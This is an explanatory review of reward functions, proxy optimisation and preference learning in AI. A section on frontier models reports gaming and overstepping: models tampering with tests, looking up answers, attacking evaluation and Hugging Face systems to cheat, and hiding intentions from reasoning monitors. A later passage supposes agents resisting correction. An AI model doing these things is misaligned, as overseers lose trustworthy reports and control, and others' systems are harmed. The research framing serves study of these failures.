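Temporal indifference removes the need for memory. Let the empty history have a utility of zero, and let the reward for a step be the utility of a history that consists of that step alone. The condition then forces the following equation, which is the Bellman equation with a discount that can differ from step to step:

utility of a step followed by a future = reward for the step + discount for the step × utility of the future

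The team also published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The theorem establishes which conditions a goal must meet for a reward to represent it, but not whether people's goals meet them. Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person may have a consistent goal and still choose badly.

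### Where memory helps

The two-state task violates temporal indifference, which does not allow an earlier step to reverse the designer's preference between the same two futures. In this task, she wants action 2 in the right state if the agent took action 1 in the left state, and action 1 if it took action 2.

A larger state solves this problem. If the agent's state on the right also records which action it took on the left, the right-hand position has two states, one for each earlier action. The designer can then give one point for taking action 2 on the right after action 1 on the left, one point for taking action 1 after action 2, and nothing for anything else. An agent that uses different actions in the two positions earns a point on every visit to the right, and an agent that repeats its action earns none. Recording the first direction of travel would solve the same problem in the grid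 task.

One reply to Abel and colleagues is that they proved a limit on rewards without memory, and designers can add memory. They anticipated this objection, but kept to Markov rewards because those are standard in the field and because a reward that depends on the entire history may be impractical to learn from. If ten different things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps, and an agent will hardly ever see the same one twice. The reply is strongest when the reward needs only a short record of the history, as in both of these tasks.

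In another of their examples, the problem has nothing to do with memory. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in the other state, but action 2 keeps the agent where it is, so it never reaches the other state. No reward can favour this policy over "always 2", because the two produce identical experience. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that policies matter only through the histories they produce. That assumption is reasonable if the designer cares only about what happens. But she might also care what the agent would do in an emergency that never arises in training, and a reward based on experience cannot express that preference.

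### Limits on averages, and dislike of risk

The delivery goal in the table is an example of a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can break both independence and continuity. Suppose a courier robot can choose among three daily plans:

| Plan | Deliveries | Traffic violations |
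|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

A is better than B, because B exceeds the limit of one violation. Suppose the robot now tosses a coin each morning to choose between two options. Tossing between A and C gives 11 deliveries and half a violation on average, while tossing between B and C gives 15 deliveries and one violation, which is within the limit. The gamble with B is therefore better, even though both gambles include the same chance of C, and this violates independence. Continuity also fails, because C is worse than A and better than B, but no gamble between A and B is exactly as good as C. Adding even a tiny chance of B to A breaks the limit and makes the gamble worse than C.

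The obvious single reward is the number of deliveries minus a penalty for each violation. With a penalty below 5, the best plan is B every day, which breaks the limit. With a penalty above 5, the best plan is C every day. With a penalty of exactly 5, B and C both score 10, as does every mixture of them, so the reward does not favour the half-and-half mixture the designer wants. Engineers can still train an agent for a goal like this, but they must track two quantities and give the agent a limit as well as a reward.

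Dislike of risk can break the conditions in more than one way. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses another 0 or 1. The goal is a high average total with a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the total is spread. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what chance gave it, its total is always 1. With a penalty of three times the variance, the scores are 0.75 and 1, so the agent should choose the opposite, which requires knowing what chance gave it. Bowling and colleagues identify temporal indifference as the condition that fails. Adding the first result to the state solves the problem.

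But a variance penalty also violates independence, and adding memory cannot fix that. A certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1. Suppose each now has an even chance of being replaced by 0. The gamble between 2 and 0 has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2, while the gamble between 1 and 0 scores −0.25. The agent should therefore prefer the gamble with the smaller prize. Probably no one wants that, so the problem here may be a badly chosen goal rather than a weakness of rewards. A designer could instead express caution by giving each extra unit of the total less utility than the one before, which satisfies independence and needs only a record of the total so far.

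Some people's caution does not fit that pattern either. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices in 1953. In the first, many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Within each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is one million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so by independence, someone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance of one million. People still disagree about whether those who choose otherwise are making a mistake or have a legitimate wish for certainty that no expected reward can represent.

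### Why an ill-defined goal breaks completeness

An ill-defined objective most directly breaks the completeness condition, because some pairs of outcomes have no agreed ranking. Completeness allows indifference, such as between an apple and a banana, because a reward can give both the same number. But as Bowling and colleagues note, someone who cannot compare justice with mercy has no preference, not even indifference, for a reward to represent.

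If the patient's two options, amputation or no amputation, had equal rewards, adding one month of life to either would determine the choice. If the rewards were unequal, they would determine it from the start. A larger state does not help, because the gap is in the patient's preferences rather than the agent's records.

The definitions that Abel and colleagues used in 2021 can hide such a gap. They allowed Alice to leave some policies unranked, and counted a reward as expressing her ordering if it respected every comparison she made. Such a reward still ranks all the other pairs, so Bob will also act on rankings that Alice never made.

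Several rewards together can express an incomplete preference if one outcome counts as better only when it scores higher on all of them. Suppose the patient is sure that her leg is worth more than two years of life and less than ten. One reward can value the leg at two years and another at ten. If amputation would add twelve years, it scores higher than keeping the leg on both rewards. If it would add one year, it scores lower on both. If it would add five, it scores higher on the first and lower on the second, so neither option counts as better. This describes her state of mind accurately, but a learning procedure needs a direction in which to change the policy, and where the rewards conflict they give opposite directions. Somebody has to add a rule, such as asking the patient or keeping the leg by default, and that rule is a further choice about the objective.

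In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among the assumptions that their field too rarely examines, though they think "dogma" is too harsh a word for it. They ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they note that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. They would keep reward, but they want designers to recognise that writing down a reward function forces the goal to meet all five conditions, and to be open to other ways of describing goals.

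The theorem applies less neatly to the other kinds of ill-defined objective. A doctor's unstated preference may meet all five conditions, in which case the only difficulty is finding it. When people disagree, each person's ranking may be complete, but a group that ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees will leave many pairs unranked. A group that votes may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which breaks transitivity. The dialysis patient has one ranking before treatment and another after it, and the theorem applies to each separately but doesn't determine which to use.

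### Is reward enough for intelligence?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim differs from the reward hypothesis, though people often confuse the two. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might need to understand conversation in order to predict a mess. The paper's best evidence was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames in Go. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together, with no reward until the end of a game, when it received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

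"Reward is enough" suggests that the choice of reward may hardly matter for producing intelligence. An agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a company. If that is right, it helps anyone who wants to produce intelligence but not someone who wants a good doctor, because the agent would use its abilities to collect pebbles. The paper also notes that for vague goals, where people can say only "I'll know it when I see it", the reward can come from human feedback. The person giving the feedback then has to rank the outcomes, one judgement at a time.

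Later that year, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an intelligent agent needs several separate rewards. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues argued that some reasonable compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose one way of driving scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for each. A passenger might well want the third on every trip, but with any weights that add up to one, it scores 4 and one of the other two scores at least 5.

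This is a sound objection to weighted sums, but not to single-number rewards in general. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores, given at the end of each trip, would give the compromise 4 and the extremes 0. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, such as safety before speed. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in speed always outweighs a small enough increase in the chance of an accident, however heavily the designer weights safety.

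*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies rewards with several components, which can express more than rewards with only one. In the two-state task, for example, one component could count uses of action 1 and the other uses of action 2. If the designer accepts only policies that score at least γ on both components, again leaving out the constant, the two mixed policies pass. The two policies that always repeat an action fail because they score 0 on one component. Bowling and colleagues point out that multidimensional rewards can express more because they give up at least one of the five conditions.

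Vamplew and colleagues also appealed to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and even an appetite for salt depends on several signals in the body. The brain may convert these into something like a common currency, but the conversion changes with circumstances, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) share many of their views but concede that this argument is too weak. A fixed formula can combine any number of drives into one reward, and the value of food can depend on hunger if hunger is part of the state.

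Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because it produces grass and grasshoppers without there being any fact about which is better. This argument works only if evolution has a goal. They call survival through replication the "terminal goal" of living things, but someone who thinks evolution has no goals will see nothing here for a reward to represent. They further argue that an animal gathering food under a limit on risk faces a constrained problem like the courier's, which violates independence. This is more convincing where the limit applies to an average. If the limit is that the animal must not die, a large penalty for death may describe its situation just as well.

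Vamplew and colleagues' most practical point for designers is that the trade-off between goals can be decided later. An agent that learns about speed, energy use and safety separately can prepare good policies for many trade-offs, and the people responsible can then choose among them and change their minds. Multicalibration similarly lets a hospital decide later how to weigh different kinds of mistakes. An agent trained on separate goals could also detect an unfamiliar trade-off and hand the decision to a person. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory, where nobody has told the system how to weigh an animal's safety against production. The designers must still decide in advance which quantities to track.

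Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety, and compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. Having several rewards is only a partial defence, since a machine that maximises a combination of them may go to similar extremes. They acknowledge that their approach does not guarantee control of a superhuman system, but expect it to make the system's decisions easier to inspect.

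### Reward as a notation for preferences

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare a reward function to a sentence, which has both a form and a meaning. The form of a reward function consists of the numbers and the rule for adding them up, and its meaning is a preference between policies. Doubling every reward changes the function's form but not its meaning, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event.

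Engineers can easily change the goal a reward expresses by accident. They often add small rewards for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take very long to learn. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and sets the daily goal of beating the previous day's time. The best way to meet the daily goal repeatedly is to improve, slip back and improve again. If slipping back loses as much reward as improving gains, the runner no longer benefits from this cycle. A theorem from 1999 gives the general form that such added rewards must have to leave the best policy unchanged.

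If reward is a notation, designers can compare it with others. Abel and Ho list more than ten and classify several as able to express more than Markov reward, including limits on averages, strict priorities and formulas about the order of events. With Markov reward, the Bellman equation breaks a long problem into single steps, which makes good policies easier to compute. Abel and Ho say that strict priorities lose this advantage. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for abandoning the reward function, on the grounds that maximising it makes an agent's plans uninterpretable and restricts the possible solutions. Part of the objection is that a single total does not show which events produced it.

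A richer notation would let the courier's designer state the limit on traffic violations directly, and let the doctor record that the patient has not decided about her leg. Neither this notation nor a reward can specify what the agent should do about the leg, because that depends on a preference the patient does not yet have.

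## What optimisation does to whatever the objective leaves out

Designers who cannot state a goal exactly usually write down something close to it and train on that. A roughly right objective can still produce behaviour far from what they intended, because a learner that keeps raising its objective will give up any amount of what the objective leaves out for a small gain in what it includes.

Suppose a hospital divides 100 hours of staff time between treating patients (a) and talking to them (b). The true value of a split is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either is worth less than the one before. The hospital can measure only treatment, so the objective is a alone. The table shows what happens as an optimiser raises a from 20.

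| Hours of treatment (the proxy) | Hours of talking | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises the true value, because treatment was short of time. The true value peaks at the equal split, and every further gain in the proxy lowers it. The last hour moved to treatment does the most damage, adding 0.05 to one term and taking 1 from the other, and the final value of 10 is the lowest any split can have. Someone who checked only up to 50 hours would have concluded that the proxy was good. The harm depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were a + b, every split would be worth 100 and optimising the proxy would do no harm.

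### Attributes that the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person always wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The objective counts only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. Otherwise, lowering an omitted attribute slightly would free resources to raise a counted one, so the optimiser would not have finished.

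This need not be a disaster. The hospital's loss is limited because talking time cannot fall below zero. The loss is guaranteed to grow without limit, whichever attributes the objective counts, only if two conditions hold. First, states of the world that are extreme enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the achievable states above any given level of utility must form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded.) Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Without the first condition, a large loss is still possible, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

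Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The agent could leave omitted attributes as they are, though this means protecting things that nobody has listed. Or a person could keep revising the objective so that it includes whatever currently matters most. For the hospital, that means rewarding treatment only up to 50 hours. Revision is sure to help only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

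### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer might find a proxy that leaves things out but is safe to optimise without supervision. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's expected return while lowering the true expected return.

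In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot cleans or skips each room with certainty.

Letting the robot act at random removes this safety. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy now favours the worse plan. Skalse and colleagues studied problems with finitely many states and actions and a Markov reward. They proved that when every random policy is available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does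 and trivial ones that rate all policies equally. The same holds even if only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. But if the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the learner would never find either of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. Under it, a proxy correlated with the true reward counts as hackable only if optimising it produces a lower true return than some reference policy does. Designers mostly need to know how much optimisation it takes for the true return to fall that low, which the theorems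 do not establish.

### How true quality changes as optimisation continues

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Their proxies were small reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the team treated a larger reward model's score as true quality. The larger model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the team used to train and check the proxies.

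The team then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original's. The gain in true quality followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
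- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial benefit and β how fast it wears off, and the team fitted both to the data. True quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better answers. Penalising movement away from the original policy, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early.

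Ordinary measurement error cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. The true quality of an answer that scores two points above average is then expected to be one point above average. Selecting for higher scores therefore still raises quality on average, by half as much as it raises the score. For quality to fall, extreme errors must be more common than in a normal distribution, or the proxy must overrate something that optimisation makes more frequent.

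Later work confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplied one. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. When M is the limit, extra data helps so slowly that doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion. The rule fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though for the smallest reward models it did hardly better than a plain logarithm. These tests also used a large model in place of people. Fresh feedback helps too,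 but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that each round of retraining the reward model on it brings a smaller gain.

A more accurate proxy may not be a safer one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, and other models to write stories that the judges preferred. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a reference model on a fixed test. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered at once produced writers with a higher peak rating from the reference model. With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer reached with an untrained version of the judge. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, a fixed test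 cannot measure how a judge will rate the unfamiliar stories that optimisation produces.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

Frontier models now write and run code, so they can sometimes raise a score by interfering with the test. METR, an independent evaluator, looked for suspiciously high scores from OpenAI's o3 model, then read every run in the three task families where it had found hacking (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It found many more attempts, most of which had not shown up in the scores because they had failed.

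*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects results from several evaluators. The table combines some of these results with Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos Preview, taken from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's report on that model.

| Measured by | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | One task with five versions of the instructions | Hacking in 70% to 95% of runs; 80% with "Please do not cheat" |
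| METR, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding test | Attempted hacking in about 80% of runs |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a software test | 63% of successful answers looked up, not worked out |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems | 37.5%; 20.0% when told not to hack |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview on impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3%; 3.8% when told not to hack |
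| Transluce, August 2026 | Coding agents in real use | Severe cheating in nearly 2% of transcripts |

These rates are not comparable, because a model can only hack, fail or give up on an impossible task, and the evaluators counted different things as hacking. The figure from real use is probably the best guide to what users encounter, but it covers only severe cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with strict rules about which systems they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. One exercise was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

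More capable models do not reliably cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, and the studies that Rogero collects have conflicting results. But greater ability can make each case of cheating more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

High rates of hacking on tests do not by themselves show that the training objective caused it. Rogero describes more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who gave o3 information in which the user's instructions conflicted with what the grader preferred. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. Penalising visible signs of hacking can also go wrong. When developers monitored a model's written reasoning and made the result part of the reward, the monitor became another proxy, and the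 model could learn to hide its intentions and go on hacking.

### Learning the wrong goal from a correct objective

A system can learn the wrong goal even when the objective leaves nothing out, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that earns reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that heads for that corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner-seeking mouse still navigates expertly to the corner. This is a case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, in which equally good models behave differently outside the training data.

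Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. A corner-seeking mouse can lose at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop with the mouse still seeking the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of such mazes is no larger than the error allowed in training. They suggest minimising the worst expected regret instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible score. An adversary keeps choosing the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short, so a corner-seeking mouse soon meets many with the cheese elsewhere. Any policy within 0.01 of the best on this measure is also within 0.01 of the best possible score on any mix of the available mazes. In experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary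 training but sometimes failed.

The remedy requires a correct reward in the unusual mazes, so it cannot fix a bad proxy. A better proxy would not help the mouse, because its reward was already correct. Rogero describes models that were trained to find pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and counts this as reward hacking. If the labels were correct, the case is more like the mouse's, because the data did not separate the disease from the hospital.

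### Is there a safe limit to optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The argument starts from the premises that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and network size are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developer wants.

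They then discuss recent theorems about the error, meaning the proxy score minus the true value. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, the highest-scoring models really are good. If extreme errors are more common, most of the highest scorers have large errors, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, since errors can grow in any of the many respects that the objective ignores. Predicting when optimisation will stop helping would require a formula for the true goal, which nobody has. They also expect a capable agent to resist correction, because being stopped would lower its score, so the damage might be permanent.

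The two gaps are hard to dispute. The claim about extreme errors is much less certain, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions and nobody has measured which case applies to a general-purpose system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some support, though its result is also about a model. In that model, as Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an agent that optimises over a large enough range of outcomes very probably causes a catastrophe.

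Developers may not need a fixed limit even if they can't predict when further training will start to reduce quality. They could collect fresh human judgements during training and stop when quality falls. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose earlier version they can restore, but much riskier for an agent that can hide its failures or do permanent damage. AISI's findings give some reason to worry about hidden failures.

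A limit also needs a unit and a value. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity, but give no figure. KL divergence is an obvious unit, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. In the hospital, the right limit is 50 hours of treatment, but nobody could work that out without knowing the value of talking to patients. A cautious limit of 30 hours would avoid the decline, but the true value would be 13.8, which is below the maximum.

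### Leaving less out

Careful design can narrow the gap. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for non-experts. The designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. On a car journey, for example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and driving smoothly matters because it spares passengers discomfort. Each basic objective then gets at least one measurable outcome, such as the length of the trip in seconds. An algorithm uses the causal links between outcomes to choose the least burdensome set that accounts for all of them. Finally, a person compares pairs of invented trips, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining ways to weight the outcomes.

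In the hospital example, asking why treatment matters might well have brought up the time spent talking to patients. But adding that time to the objective would not be enough. Shi and Knox combine outcomes in a weighted sum, and as in Vamplew and colleagues' driving example, no set of weights scores the compromise above both extremes. With unequal weights, the best score comes from spending all 100 hours on one activity, which has a true value of 10. The equal split wins only if the outcomes include diminishing returns, for example by counting √a and √b. The framework allows this, but the designer has to know that it is needed.

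It also assumes that every basic objective has a measurable outcome. Where none exists, Shi and Knox suggest breaking the objective into more concrete parts or redefining it, but this may drop whatever was hard to measure. One of their examples uses peak acceleration as a measure for avoiding collisions. Braking hard to miss a pedestrian worsens a car's score, so a car trained on that measure alone might brake too gently. To avoid such problems, they suggest using several measures, so that a system can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

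The last step works only if the person can answer the questions. Most passengers could probably say, after some thought, whether a smoother ride is worth five more minutes. The patient who is undecided about her leg could not make the comparison, and if the procedure required an answer, her guess would help set the weights.

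## Learning the objective from people

Shi and Knox's procedure helps a person write down an objective, but the person still has to finish before training starts. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks the field should stop working this way. AI has long followed what he calls the standard model, in which people build systems to optimise "a fixed, known objective". Russell writes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that this model has been increasingly successful but will become untenable in real-world applications, where people struggle to specify objectives completely and correctly.

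Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed instead that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour. The uncertainty matters only if the machine can learn more. A machine that could learn nothing further would maximise the probability-weighted average of the possible objectives, which is a fixed objective like any other. If it can still learn, it may do better by watching, asking or waiting.

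Researchers have three main methods for learning an objective from people.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recordings of what people do | A reward function |
| Reward modelling | People's choices between pairs of outputs | A network that scores new outputs |
| Assistance game | A person's actions while the machine works alongside | A policy that acts on its current estimate of what the person wants |

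All three also need a rule that connects what people want with what they do, and the designers choose that rule before learning starts.

### Inferring reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The first algorithms, from the early 2000s, chose the reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later work allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose noisily, with better options more likely:

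probability of a course of action ∝ exp(β × its total reward)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the procedure looks for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person who can reach her destination equally well by grass or by pavement. She always takes the pavement if the grass is forbidden, and takes each route half the time if it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out treating the two possibilities as equally likely, then sees her take the pavement. The probability that the grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, because she is twice as likely to take the pavement if the grass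 is forbidden as if it is allowed.

The method works badly when people keep making the same mistake. Suppose a patient wants to take her tablets every day but remembers only one day in three. The noisy-choice rule treats errors as random slips that become rarer as more is at stake, so the best-fitting explanation is that she doesn't much want the tablets. More days of the same behaviour would strengthen that conclusion.

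### Separating wants from mistakes

A better rule for how people make mistakes would help, but we cannot learn one from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The patient may be forgetful but want to be well. She may dislike the side effects and weigh them perfectly. She may even want to be ill but be hopeless at getting what she wants. All three combinations predict the same behaviour.

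Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The result holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this rule favours the wrong explanations. One very short explanation is that the patient wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. Another is that she wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, while a sensible explanation also has to include which of her actions are mistakes.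 Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. But anyone who hopes that enough data and a general preference for simplicity will reveal what people want now has to show why they would. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they presumably share some such assumptions. For instance, a designer could let the patient's statement that she keeps forgetting outweigh her record of missed tablets. That would be sensible, but the designer would have chosen the rule rather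 than learned it from her behaviour.

### Robots that ask about neglected features

A robot can reduce this ambiguity by asking. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to her, or she may have had too much else to attend to. In the paper's version of the noisy-choice formula, each feature has its own β, which multiplies the feature's weight. The demonstrations look the same whether β or the weight is close to zero, so the robot cannot tell from them which one it is.

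The method first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It then compares this variation with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter, to infer which features the person most probably neglected. The robot tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned people's rewards significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or with more demonstrations alone.

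The robot can ask only about features on an existing list, and a language model predicts beforehand which of them will matter. If nobody had listed noise as a feature, the robot would never ask whether it was too loud. The method therefore helps more with goals that people know but have not shown the robot than with considerations that nobody has thought of.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

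People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this ability to train agents without a well-specified reward function. People compare examples of the agent's behaviour and say which is better. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent learns from the model's scores while people make more comparisons. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, reported that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough, and that the system learned to make a simulated robot do backflips. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to the method and tested it on nine Atari games. It beat imitation of the experts in seven and outplayed humans in two, without using the games' own scores.

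The same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train chatbots. The usual rule for linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70% of people prefer A, the formula implies a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reward modelling is therefore supervised learning with people's choices as the labels.

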